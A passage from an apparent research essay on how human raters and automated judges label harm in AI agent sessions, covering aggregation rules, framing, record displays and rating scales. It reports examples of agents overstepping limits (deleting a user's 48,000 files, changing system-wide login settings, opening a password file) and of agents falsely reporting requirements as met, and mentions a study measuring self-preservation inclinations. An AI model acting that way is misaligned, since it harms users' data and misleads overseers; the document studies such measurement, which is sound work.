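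The same study used a different rule for combining observations when raters judged the models' reasoning. An inclination toward self-preservation counted only if it lasted until the end, not if the model considered it and then rejected it. Both rules are defensible, since thinking about something harmful is less serious than planning to do it. But the choice of rule matters a lot when a model starts toward something harmful and then changes course.

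Lu and colleagues gave the same either-plan rule to an automated judge that labeled planned actions at scale. Three of them checked 50 of its labels by hand, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 90%. This is evidence that the judge followed the rule fairly well, but not that the rule is good.

Any-step rules are common in tests of agents. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) used one for agents that operate phones and had raters mark the first unsafe step. In *LPS-Bench*, a record is safe only if every planning step and tool use meets the safety criterion for that task. An agent fails if it relies on an unverified assumption. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files would probably fail for that reason alone, even if the user had not needed any of the files.

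*Risky-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an overall judgment. Raters label the agent's behavior "throughout the interaction" as unsafe if the agent goes along with or fails to reject a risk the researchers planted, and as safe if the agent refuses, mitigates or redirects the risk. An agent that follows a risky instruction and then repairs the damage seems to fit both descriptions, so raters have to decide which matters more.

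The choice can change the harm rate considerably. Here are five invented sessions, with the labels that a reasonable rater might give.

| What the agent did | Any-step rule | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task without incident | Safe | Safe |
| Deleted a folder the user needed, noticed, and restored it within a minute | Harmful | Safe |
| Opened a password file it had no reason to read, then closed it | Harmful | Safe |
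| Permanently deleted the user's photos | Harmful | Harmful |
| Posted a patient's age, street and illness in three separate messages that identify the patient only when read together | Safe | Harmful |

The harm rate is 60% under the any-step rule and 40% under the overall judgment, and the labels differ for three of the five sessions. Under the any-step rule, a session counts as harmful even if the AI repairs its mistake. Raters applying this rule also miss the privacy violation if they judge each message separately. With more sessions like the last one, the any-step rule would give the lower rate.

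An any-step rule also makes long sessions look worse. The records in *OS-Sentinel* range from 2 to 46 steps. Suppose a rater mistakes 1% of harmless steps for harmful ones, independently at each step. A harmless record of 2 steps would then have a 2% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one of 46 steps would have a 37% chance. An agent that takes more steps to do the same work would have a higher measured harm rate, even if it never did anything harmful.

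The best experimental evidence on combining observations comes from judgments of photographs and online comments. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and rules for a discussion forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters said whether each feature was present, without knowing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater said yes to any of the three. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 raters judged each item under each procedure.

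The feature checklist produced more violations for all four codes. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling raters what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy, did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people judge violations as a whole, so a researcher can't reproduce their verdicts by collecting facts and applying a rule.

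Part of the gap may be mechanical, because a rater who is unsure about all three features has three chances to say yes, and one yes is enough to count as a violation. People who judged violations directly also reported fewer of the features. But they chose features to explain a verdict they had already given, so those who had said "no violation" had little reason to choose any. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the two procedures give different results, but weaker evidence about why. For agents, it suggests that raters given a checklist of unsafe actions could report harm more often than raters asked directly whether the agent broke the same rules.

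### Whether to use tight rules or open judgment

The main argument for tight rules is that they make labels consistent, as the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 shows. Röttger and colleagues add that disagreement becomes more useful, because it means that either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Other people can also read the rules and object to them. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses language models to label each case by checking it against a written rule. Their labels matched those of human raters 81.6% of the time on average.

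Even detailed rules leave some cases unsettled. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety used the benchmark's complete definitions and rules to classify 50 unsafe agent records. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the type of harm, but were less consistent about how the agent had failed. Shang and colleagues kept the full definitions on the screen while raters worked, and the raters' agreement had an alpha of 0.742. That figure excludes eight items, four because the situation was unclear and four because several labels were defensible, so it overstates how clear the instructions are.

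A more serious objection to tight rules is that they may encode only their author's view. If the guidelines define changing the subject as a safe response, 20 raters can all label it safe even if none of them believes it is. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the guidelines has to choose one belief and may overlook the people most affected by the harm.

Open judgment avoids this but is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per case. One study they cite had 641 people rate the toxicity of only 15 posts. When raters disagree, it is also hard to tell a different opinion from a careless mistake. Taking a majority vote then discards the range of opinion that the developer paid to collect.

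Whether raters should apply a written rule or make open judgments depends on what the harm rate is meant to measure. The claim "The agent broke our policy in 5% of sessions" requires raters to apply the policy as strictly as possible, while "Most people would consider 5% of these sessions harmful" requires open judgments. A developer that trains a model on policy labels has good reason to also collect open judgments for a sample of the same cases, since differences between the two show where the policy departs from what people think.

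Researchers can also show how much a rule affects harm judgments. ASSEBench, a dataset of 2,293 agent records introduced by *AgentAuditor* (2025), uses separate strict and lenient standards for borderline cases. According to *DRAFT* (2026), a later paper that uses the dataset, it does this because safety rules are not always precise. Applying both standards gives a range for the harm rate, and a wide range indicates that many cases are borderline. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each case, which most labeling projects don't do. If a developer later decided that opening an unneeded password file should not count as harmful, it could find the sessions that raters had marked harmful for that reason and recalculate the rate.

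## How the AI's action is described to the rater

Raters given the same question and rules may still choose different labels if they read different descriptions of the case. A description of the 48,000 deleted files could say that Claude Code deleted them, or that a developer deleted them while using Claude Code. It could mention or leave out the test environment the agent was setting up, the lack of a backup, and the apology. Raters could see the whole record, a summary, or only the command that removed the files.

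Some choices in describing the AI's action, such as whether to mention that there was no backup, change the facts available to the rater. A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because the same content is presented differently. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Gamliel in which people accepted physician-assisted suicide more readily when the text said "not prolonging life" instead of "ending life".

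Changing the actor from a person to an AI leaves the act and its result the same, but people may assume different things about what the actor intended, how competent it was and whether it could have done otherwise.

### Whether people judge an AI more harshly than a person

Laakasuo and colleagues ran eight experiments on this question with 5,837 participants. In the first, 628 people read about a man who had been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and would probably never wake up. The researchers randomly varied whether his doctor was a human or a robot, and whether the doctor turned off life support or kept it on. Participants rated how much they morally approved of the decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

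Participants' approval of turning off life support was 0.76 points lower when the robot made the decision. Their approval of keeping it on did not detectably differ. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the 0.76-point gap is fairly large. If the ratings formed a bell curve centered on the cut-off between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a shift of this size would move more than a fifth of them across the cut-off.

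The table shows how much more people approved of ending life support when the doctor was human. This gap was smaller in some versions of the story.

| Experiment | Participants | Situation | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 628 | Unconscious patient, survey in English | 0.76 |
| 1b | 301 | Unconscious patient, survey in Czech | 0.52 |
| 4 | 830, about 200 of them for this situation | Conscious patient who asks to die | 0.29 (not significant) |
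| 5 | 1,089, about half of them for this situation | Unconscious patient, highly competent doctor | 0.15 (not significant) |

Experiment 4 compared four procedures for a conscious patient. The gap was significant for three, including deep sedation to end the patient's life. It was not significant for withdrawing treatment, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the gap varied among the four procedures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people stop minding a robot doctor when the patient is conscious. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection.

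In experiment 5, a short passage described the human or AI doctor either as precise and praised by colleagues or as someone who constantly made mistakes. When the human and the AI were both described as highly competent, people approved about equally of their decisions to turn off life support. However, people now approved more of the human's decision to keep it on, by 0.47 points, so it still mattered who decided.

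Two further experiments, with 285 Finnish speakers and 401 English speakers, tested what happens when an AI only gives advice. Participants approved less of turning off life support when an AI made the recommendation, averaged over human and robot decision-makers, than when humans made both the recommendation and the decision. The difference was 0.57 points in the first experiment and 0.77 in the second. Describing an AI as a human's adviser may therefore not remove the gap.

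The last experiment had no human doctor for comparison. It randomly varied how the robot's algorithm worked and how accurate its past predictions had been. The 1,097 participants approved of the decision slightly more (by 0.21 points) when the robot could explain its method, and approval rose by about 0.02 points with each additional percentage point of accuracy. Laakasuo and colleagues registered their plans in advance but treat all eight experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

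Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, found a difference in the other direction. They randomly assigned 281 people to read about violations by humans or by machines, such as a dog trainer or a dog-training robot jabbing a dog to make it do tricks. Each person judged six scenarios covering harm, unfairness, betrayal and other kinds of wrongdoing.

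| Judgment | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Share of answers calling the act intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |

The gap in wrongness is small, a tenth the size of the gap in blame. It is also less certain than its *p*-value of .026 suggests, because the analysis apparently treats several ratings from the same person as independent. An earlier study in the same paper also found that people judged machines' violations slightly less wrong than humans', but it did not randomly assign people to rate machines or humans. It compared new ratings of machines with ratings of humans that other researchers had collected years before.

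In some pairs of scenarios, the person and the AI do different things. In one pair, a person tells a woman that she looks like an overweight bulldog in a photo, while an image-labeling website identifies her selfie as an overweight bulldog. The person is insulting her, but the website has probably malfunctioned. Some of the difference in blame may therefore come from what was done rather than who did it.

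*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 628 people read about a human and a machine that each acted independently in settings such as automated driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever one broke a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

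*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, covers 162 studies comparing how people respond to artificial and human partners that perform equally well. A meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 146 of these studies. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. People assigned less responsibility to artificial partners (*g* = −0.51, from 12 studies) and saw them as less capable of intentional action (*g* = −0.71, from 11 studies).

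The responsibility gap was −0.63 in nine online studies that asked people to imagine an interaction. It was −0.19, and not significant, in three laboratory studies with a real-time interaction. A rater who reads a record is more like the people in the online studies. However, the review only covers people who took part in an interaction or imagined doing so. Raters are usually outside observers, so the review's averages may not apply to harm labels.

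### What could explain the different results

The experiments asked different questions, which may explain some but not all of the disagreement between their results. Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether people approved of a decision, while Zhou and colleagues combined measures of responsibility, which can mean credit as well as blame. But results also differed among experiments that asked about blame. People blamed machines less than humans in Maninger and Shank's experiment, equally in those of Meier and colleagues, and more in one of the trolley experiments.

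The kind of machine probably matters too. Maninger and Shank's scenarios include a smart home system that turns up the television and a weight-loss kiosk that insults a customer. Participants rated the machines' ability to change the outcome at 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.60 for humans. It makes sense to blame a kiosk less than a person if the kiosk could hardly have done anything else. Meier and colleagues described machines that acted on their own, which leaves less reason to excuse them.

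The studies also differ in how clear it was that someone had done wrong. In the experiments by Meier and colleagues, the machines either broke a norm or followed it. A doctor deciding whether to end life support has no such simple rule, so people may rely more on whether they trust the doctor's judgment. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated artificial partners as less competent than human ones (*g* = −0.46), even though the review only included artificial partners that performed as well as the humans. This fits the finding that describing both doctors as highly competent nearly closed the gap for turning off life support.

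People may also hold humans and machines to different norms. Maninger and Shank cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a human pilot more than an automated drone for canceling an approved military strike, apparently because the pilot was part of a chain of command and defied it.

Together, these explanations suggest that people blame simple devices little, blame autonomous machines about as much as they blame humans for clearly breaking a rule, and distrust machines when the right decision is uncertain. None of the experiments tested this account as a whole, and the account doesn't easily explain the trolley result, since the switch to the side track worked equally well for the AI and the railway worker.

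The action's outcome may also affect judgments. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer in which a human or robot unknowingly polluted groundwater. When no harm resulted, people judged the robot's action more wrong than the human's. Developers often test AI agents in simulated environments where nobody gets hurt, so telling raters this could affect how they compare the agents with human workers.

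If a developer only wants to compare two AI agents, a general tendency to judge AI more harshly or leniently matters less, because it would affect both. The comparison could still go wrong if the agents are described differently. Raters might expect more of an agent called "our most capable model" than of one called "an experimental script". Mentioning another party could also shift the blame. The results of Meier and colleagues suggest that raters might blame an agent less if only its description says that the user had switched off the permission prompts.

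### Human-like language about AI

Reports on the deleted files said that Claude Code "apologized". People also commonly write that an AI "decided", "thought" or "panicked". Critics worry that such language misleads people about what AI systems are and who is responsible for them.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning people in the United States to read seven or eight pages about large language models or about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each text had one version with human-like language and one without. For example, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them".

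Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. In one task, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed because a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works.

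The analysis used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the language had an effect and that it had none. With both technologies combined, the data favored no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence about the AI's responsibility was also inconclusive.

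These comparisons used 718 of the study's 815 responses. The other 97 came from people who read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. After reading, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. These changes come from comparing answers before and after reading, not from comparing randomly assigned groups. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the drop in confidence. But the shift in views about society was very clear, which suggests that the experiment could have detected a large effect of human-like language if there had been one.

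The result is some evidence that verbs such as "think" do not by themselves change people's general opinions of AI, at least after one reading. It is weaker evidence about harm labels, because the texts described AI in general rather than a particular act. A rater might still respond differently to "Claude decided to wipe the folder" and "the program ran a command that emptied the folder", since only the first implies that the agent meant to do it. If the agent had mistaken the folder for another one, "decided" would be misleading as well as human-like.

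### Judging harm and intent from an agent's record

An agent's record contains more detail than the short stories in these experiments, but raters still have to work out what the agent was trying to do. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless-looking requests that led agents to act unsafely while operating a computer through its graphical interface. In one example, an agent that was supposed to set up an account with limited access changed the login settings for the whole system.

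An automated judge flagged sessions as harmful, and three researchers checked 166 of them. They answered four questions in order and stopped at the first "no".

| Question | Share of sessions on which all three raters agreed |
|---|---|
| Did the flagged action happen? | 94.6% |
| Was it really harmful or unjustified? | 81.2% |
| Was the user's request realistic and harmless, without asking for the harm? | 85.1% |
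| Did the agent deliberately plan the action? | 99.0% |

Fleiss' kappa for the overall verdict was 0.453, which is only moderate agreement. All three raters agreed on 70.5% of the sessions, so pairs of raters agreed about 80% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance because most verdicts were the same, with the majority of raters confirming the automated judge's finding in 79.5% of sessions.

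The raters had little trouble establishing what happened but more trouble deciding whether it was harmful. Jones and colleagues also report difficulty judging the user's intent. If someone vaguely asks an agent to clean up a folder, raters may disagree about whether the request covers deleting old backups, even if they know exactly what the agent did and why.

The near-perfect agreement about the agent's own planning is less impressive than it looks, because raters presumably answered that question only for sessions that had passed the other three. They could also read the agent's written reasoning, and had instructions to answer yes if any of it suggested deliberate action toward the harmful behavior. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Some agents, including OpenAI's Operator, do not show their reasoning, so raters would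 have to infer intent from actions alone.

The definition of intent also affects which sessions count. Jones and colleagues exclude ordinary mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they wanted to study failures that better technical skills would not fix. By that rule, the deletion of 48,000 files would probably not count, since the agent apparently misunderstood where a folder led. The exclusion suits their purpose, but a harm rate that leaves out accidents would be a poor measure of how safe users' files are.

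All the raters saw the automated judge's explanation and its list of supposedly harmful actions along with the record. The guidelines told them to ignore words such as "malicious" and "inappropriate" when checking whether an action had happened. This was a useful precaution, but the study did not randomly vary the description, so it is unclear whether the raters ignored these words. By majority vote, the raters rejected 31% of the flags the judge had rated minimal or low in severity, compared with 11% of those it had rated high or critical. Descriptions may matter most in milder cases, where there is more room for doubt.

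### How much of the record to show

Showing raters everything the AI did avoids the bias of a selective summary, but they may overlook the important parts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent system that browses the web and carries out tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants looked for incorrect results, not harm, but someone rating harm also has to notice what went wrong before judging how bad it was.

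The first study had no comparison group. Participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and its answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Many participants found the display long and repetitive.

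In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks with three kinds of summary. They recognized the agent's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks. The researchers randomized the order but not which tasks went with which summary, so the tasks with the checklist may have been easier.

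When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows that the agent took sensible steps but not whether it carried them out properly. In the deletion case, "create test environment, then remove temporary files" would look like a good plan.

The third study provides the best comparison because every participant used both the standard display and a new one, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants. The new display kept the full record but added a checklist, a list of assumptions, and links to highlighted evidence.

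| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made little difference to accuracy. Participants seemed to find errors faster, but with only 12 people the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they were wrong, possibly because the checklist repeated the agent's account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but put a green check mark next to a requirement whenever the agent had reported meeting it, even if the report was false.

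A harm-labeling display could mislead raters in the same way. If the summary of the deletion session begins with a check mark next to "test environment created", raters may not look for missing files. A list of every folder the agent changed would help them more, especially if it came from the computer's logs rather than from the agent.

A developer could test such a display in a split-ballot experiment, but some of the sessions should contain damage the developer knows about. Otherwise, if one group rated fewer sessions harmful, the developer could not tell whether its raters were less easily alarmed or missed more of the damage. Asking raters how confident they are would not settle this, because a display can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

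## Response scales and the cut-off between safe and harmful

If the only options are "safe" and "harmful", a rater who considers the deletion of the 48,000 files careless has to decide whether that counts as harm. Each rater applies their own decision threshold, the level of perceived harm at which they start calling a case harmful, and nobody else sees it. With a slider from 0 to 100, the rater can enter 60, and whoever analyzes the ratings applies one threshold to everyone.

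### Five ways to record a judgment

| Format | What it records | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Which side of the rater's own threshold the case is on | Hides how severe the harm is and how strict the rater is |
| Five or seven labeled points | Rough severity | Draws answers toward the middle, and people read labels such as "somewhat harmful" differently |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | Small differences between cases that one person rates | Suggests more precision than people have, and one person's 60 may be another's 80 |
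| Choosing the worse of two cases | Which case the rater considers worse | Produces a "worse" case even if both are harmless |
| Selecting every label that could apply | Whether the rater finds more than one label reasonable | Takes more effort, and raters may differ on what counts as reasonable |

*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) summarizes earlier findings that scales with about seven points work best and that labeling every point makes answers more reliable than labeling only the ends. Sliders usually don't label every point. However, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to avoid the ends of a labeled scale and favor the middle.

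When raters compare two cases, they only have to put them in order, so it doesn't matter that people use numbers differently. But the order alone can't give a harm rate. A developer could rank 100 sessions perfectly from best to worst without learning whether 2 or 90 of them were harmful. Comparisons may also be less useful for training. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler in which models learned more easily from ratings on a multi-point scale than from comparisons, although raters agreed with each other about equally well in both formats.

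### How the numbers on a scale change answers

In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Respondents chose a step on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for a random part of the sample and from −5 to +5 for the rest.

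Schwarz and colleagues report that 34% of respondents chose one of the bottom six points on an 11-point scale when it was labeled 0 to 10, but only 13% did when it was labeled −5 to +5. Much of the difference was at the midpoint, which 20% chose when it was labeled 5 and 9% when it was labeled 0. The average rating was 6.4 on the 0 to 10 scale and 7.3 on the −5 to +5 scale, after converting the latter to 0 to 10.

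One possible reason is that people did not want to give themselves a negative number. Schwarz and colleagues favor a different explanation, that people used the numbers to work out what the labels meant. On this account, people read 0 as an absence of success and −5 as failure. In a second experiment, 101 students gave higher ratings on the −5 to +5 scale for both their own success and their parents', and embarrassment about oneself doesn't easily explain the higher ratings for parents. In a third, 22 students saw how another person had rated their satisfaction with their own health, and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits on average when the rating was 1 out of 10, and 2.2 when it was −4, the equivalent point on the −5 to +5 scale. This is fairly direct evidence that the numbers changed the meaning of the answer, though the sample was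 tiny.

The effect does not depend on face-to-face interviews, since *The numeric values of rating scales* reports a replication with 412 adults surveyed by mail or telephone. The direction of the effect is less predictable. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analyzed an experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about its impact on people in the world, 82% chose a point on the negative side of the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. This is the opposite of the German result, where negative numbers made people avoid the low end.

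Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to show how serious they thought climate change was. Alternatively, the 0 in the middle may have made it clear where "negative" began. On the 0 to 10 scale, someone who expected slightly bad effects could have chosen 5 without realizing that it meant neutral. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bottoni and Aizpurua also describe a 1995 experiment about television advertisements in which the labels were clear opposites and people still avoided the negative numbers.

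A scale for harm has the same ambiguity, although these experiments did not involve AI. Suppose a form runs from −5, "not at all harmful", to +5, "extremely harmful". A rater might take −5 to mean that the action was beneficial, and give a harmless but useless action a 0. An analyst who converts the scale to 0–10 would then record a 5 for an action that the rater considered harmless. Numbering the same scale from 0 to 10 would probably prevent this, since a negative amount of harm makes little sense. Schwarz and colleagues recommend scales that start at zero for measuring the amount of a single quality.

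Changing a scale's numbering partway through a project is risky even if no number is negative. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a Pew Research Center experiment in which fewer people placed themselves at the midpoint of a political left–right scale when the numbers ran from 1 to 7 instead of 0 to 6.

### A hundred people rate 150 requests

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on harm ratings across a wide scale. In the study, 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, in random order, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Raters had to imagine that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer, so they were judging the harm of helping with the request.

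To get many borderline requests, the researchers started with 5,692 existing test requests and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from level 0.0 (completely benign) to level 1.0 (unambiguously harmful). For firearms, the versions ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then selected 150 requests that covered many kinds of harm. The researchers intended 64% of these to come from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% from each end of the scale.

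Raters used a whole-number scale from 0 to 100, with an example, called an anchor, defining each end. The anchor for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the anchor for 100 was a request for help trafficking children across borders. Raters placed everything else between the two according to their own values.

The raters' scores rose with the intended level of harm, but the correlation was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.59). Raters disagreed most about requests with intended harm levels of 0.4 to 0.8. One request that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A rater could see this as a researcher's question or as a dangerous one, and the request contains no information about who is asking.

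Part of this pattern follows from the scale. If a request's average rating is 7, most raters must be close to 0, and the standard deviation can't exceed about 26 points. At an average of 50, it can reach 50 points. Ratings can therefore vary more in the middle of the scale, even if people's underlying opinions differ just as much about requests at the extremes. The selection also left only one or two requests at each end, although raters agreed strongly on six clear-cut requests that the researchers added as a check. The harmful ones averaged 92.0 and the benign ones 6.6.

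Li and colleagues also examined what predicted the ratings. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation, with higher ratings for direct dangers such as crime and harm to children. Raters' characteristics explained only about 2%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from raters who scored inconsistently.

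In a further test, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted individual ratings of 50 requests. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when it was given the person's ratings of the other 100 requests, and by 25.4 points when it was given only the group's average ratings for those requests. Li and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning a person's values. But the model could also have improved by learning that a person usually gives high numbers, and the comparison does not show whether those numbers reflect a stricter view of harm or a habit of moving the slider further to the right.

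The same test shows how poorly a yes-or-no verdict represents ratings in the middle. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests as safe or harmful, was off by 40.3 points when the researchers counted its verdicts as 0 or 100, while random numbers were off by 38.6. A verdict of 0 or 100 misses a rating of 50 by 50 points, but a random number misses it by 25 on average, so WildGuard may still be useful as a filter despite its larger error. Using its estimated probability of harm instead of its verdict reduced the error to 36.4 points.

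### What extreme anchors may do to the middle

Everyone in the study by Li and colleagues saw the same two anchor examples, so the effect of the examples on the ratings is unknown. They were useful because, without them, some raters might have reserved 100 for a nuclear attack while others might have used it for any crime.

But child trafficking is such a terrible anchor that it could make other serious harms look mild. A rater who would normally give credit card fraud an 80 might give it a 50 after deciding it is at most half as bad as trafficking a child. If an analyst counts everything above 60 as harmful, the anchor would have changed the label without changing the rater's view of fraud. The clearly harmful check requests averaged 92.0, so people were still willing to use the top of the scale. But one of those requests was about destroying a skyscraper with a car bomb, which is close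 to the anchor in gravity, so the average is little evidence of how people would rate fraud.

The anchors also leave the middle of the scale undefined. A score of 50 could mean that a request is moderately harmful, that it is equally likely to be harmless or very harmful, or that the rater can't decide, and the analyst can't tell which from the score alone.

A split-ballot experiment could measure how much the example at the top of the scale affects ratings. Half of the raters would see the trafficking example at 100, and the other half would see a less extreme crime, such as selling stolen credit card numbers. If the second group gave higher scores to the same borderline requests, the anchor would be responsible. Adding a third example at 50 might make the middle of the scale clearer, but researchers would have to choose a request that they consider half as harmful as the top one. Raters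 disagree about that kind of request, so the example would partly settle the question that the ratings are supposed to answer.

### What developers lose by simplifying ratings

Developers often collect detailed ratings and then reduce them to a simpler label before training a model. Ali and colleagues tested the effects of this step with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a format that can be biased by people who tend to agree with any statement. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in different ways, trained seven language models on each version, and used another language model to score the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

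| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five points | 0.242 |
| All ratings, merged into three points | 0.225 |
| Two points, with neutral ratings removed | 0.198 |
| Five points, average rating of each response | 0.229 |
| Five points, majority rating | 0.158 |
| Five points, first rater only | 0.146 |
| Five points, only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

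The reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. Everyone answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers created the shorter scales by recoding those answers. The experiment therefore shows that discarding detail after collecting it made training less effective. It does not show that developers should ask five-point questions instead of yes-or-no questions. If people had seen only two options, some of those who chose "neutral" would have had to pick a side, and others might have answered differently too.

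Some of the versions also contained less data. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring full agreement removed most of them. The fairest comparison is between the average and the majority rating, since both reduce each response to a single rating. The average still produced a 45% larger reduction in toxicity, which suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information. With three raters and a five-point scale, though, there may be no majority, and the method then has to break the tie.

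The 85% figure also depends on the response format. It counts any difference as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", which would be the same answer on a yes-or-no question. A developer who switches from two options to five should expect raters to disagree more often, even if their opinions haven't changed.

### When several labels are reasonable

Even a single rater may find more than one label reasonable for the same action. They might call an AI's deletion of a file harmful if "harmful" covers accidents, and safe if it covers only misconduct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most labeling tasks use forced choice, which requires the rater to pick one label and does not record the other.

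Two quite different cases can look the same. Suppose 100 raters judge each case, and anyone who finds both labels reasonable is equally likely to choose either.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is reasonable | 40 raters | 55 raters |
| Both labels are reasonable | 30 raters | 0 raters |
| Only "safe" is reasonable | 30 raters | 45 raters |
| Choose "harmful" when forced to pick one | 55 raters | 55 raters |
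| Select "harmful" when allowed to pick both | 70 raters | 55 raters |

Forced choice gives 55% for both cases. A developer who wants to block anything that at least 60% of people could reasonably call harmful would need to block only case 1, but couldn't tell this from the forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model of rating, the same forced choices are compatible with infinitely many mixtures of opinion unless the instructions tell raters what to choose when several labels are reasonable.

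This matters for checking automated judges. A judge that always answered "safe" when both labels were reasonable would disagree with many raters about case 1, even if it identified the same two readings. A judge could also match the raters' forced choices but differ from them about which labels were reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity. The judges that scored best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that accounted for every reasonable label.

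That figure is the worst result, and it depends partly on simulated human answers. The language models answered in both formats, but the available human ratings were all forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of assumptions based on the models' answers, which varied widely. In a task about the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimated chance that a model choosing the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

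The experiments are a strong reason to find out what human raters would do. A developer wouldn't have to repeat the whole project, because in the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 cases was enough to correct most of the error. A small sample would also limit the extra time raters may need to consider every label.

### Adding an "unsure" option

A simpler solution is a third option for cases where both labels are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "maybe" option with exact instructions for when to choose it, and a "tie" option for comparisons. The instructions are essential because raters might click an unexplained "unsure" button for different reasons. Both labels might fit, the record might not show whether the user had a backup, or the session might be long and the rater might want to finish quickly. More information would help only in the second case.

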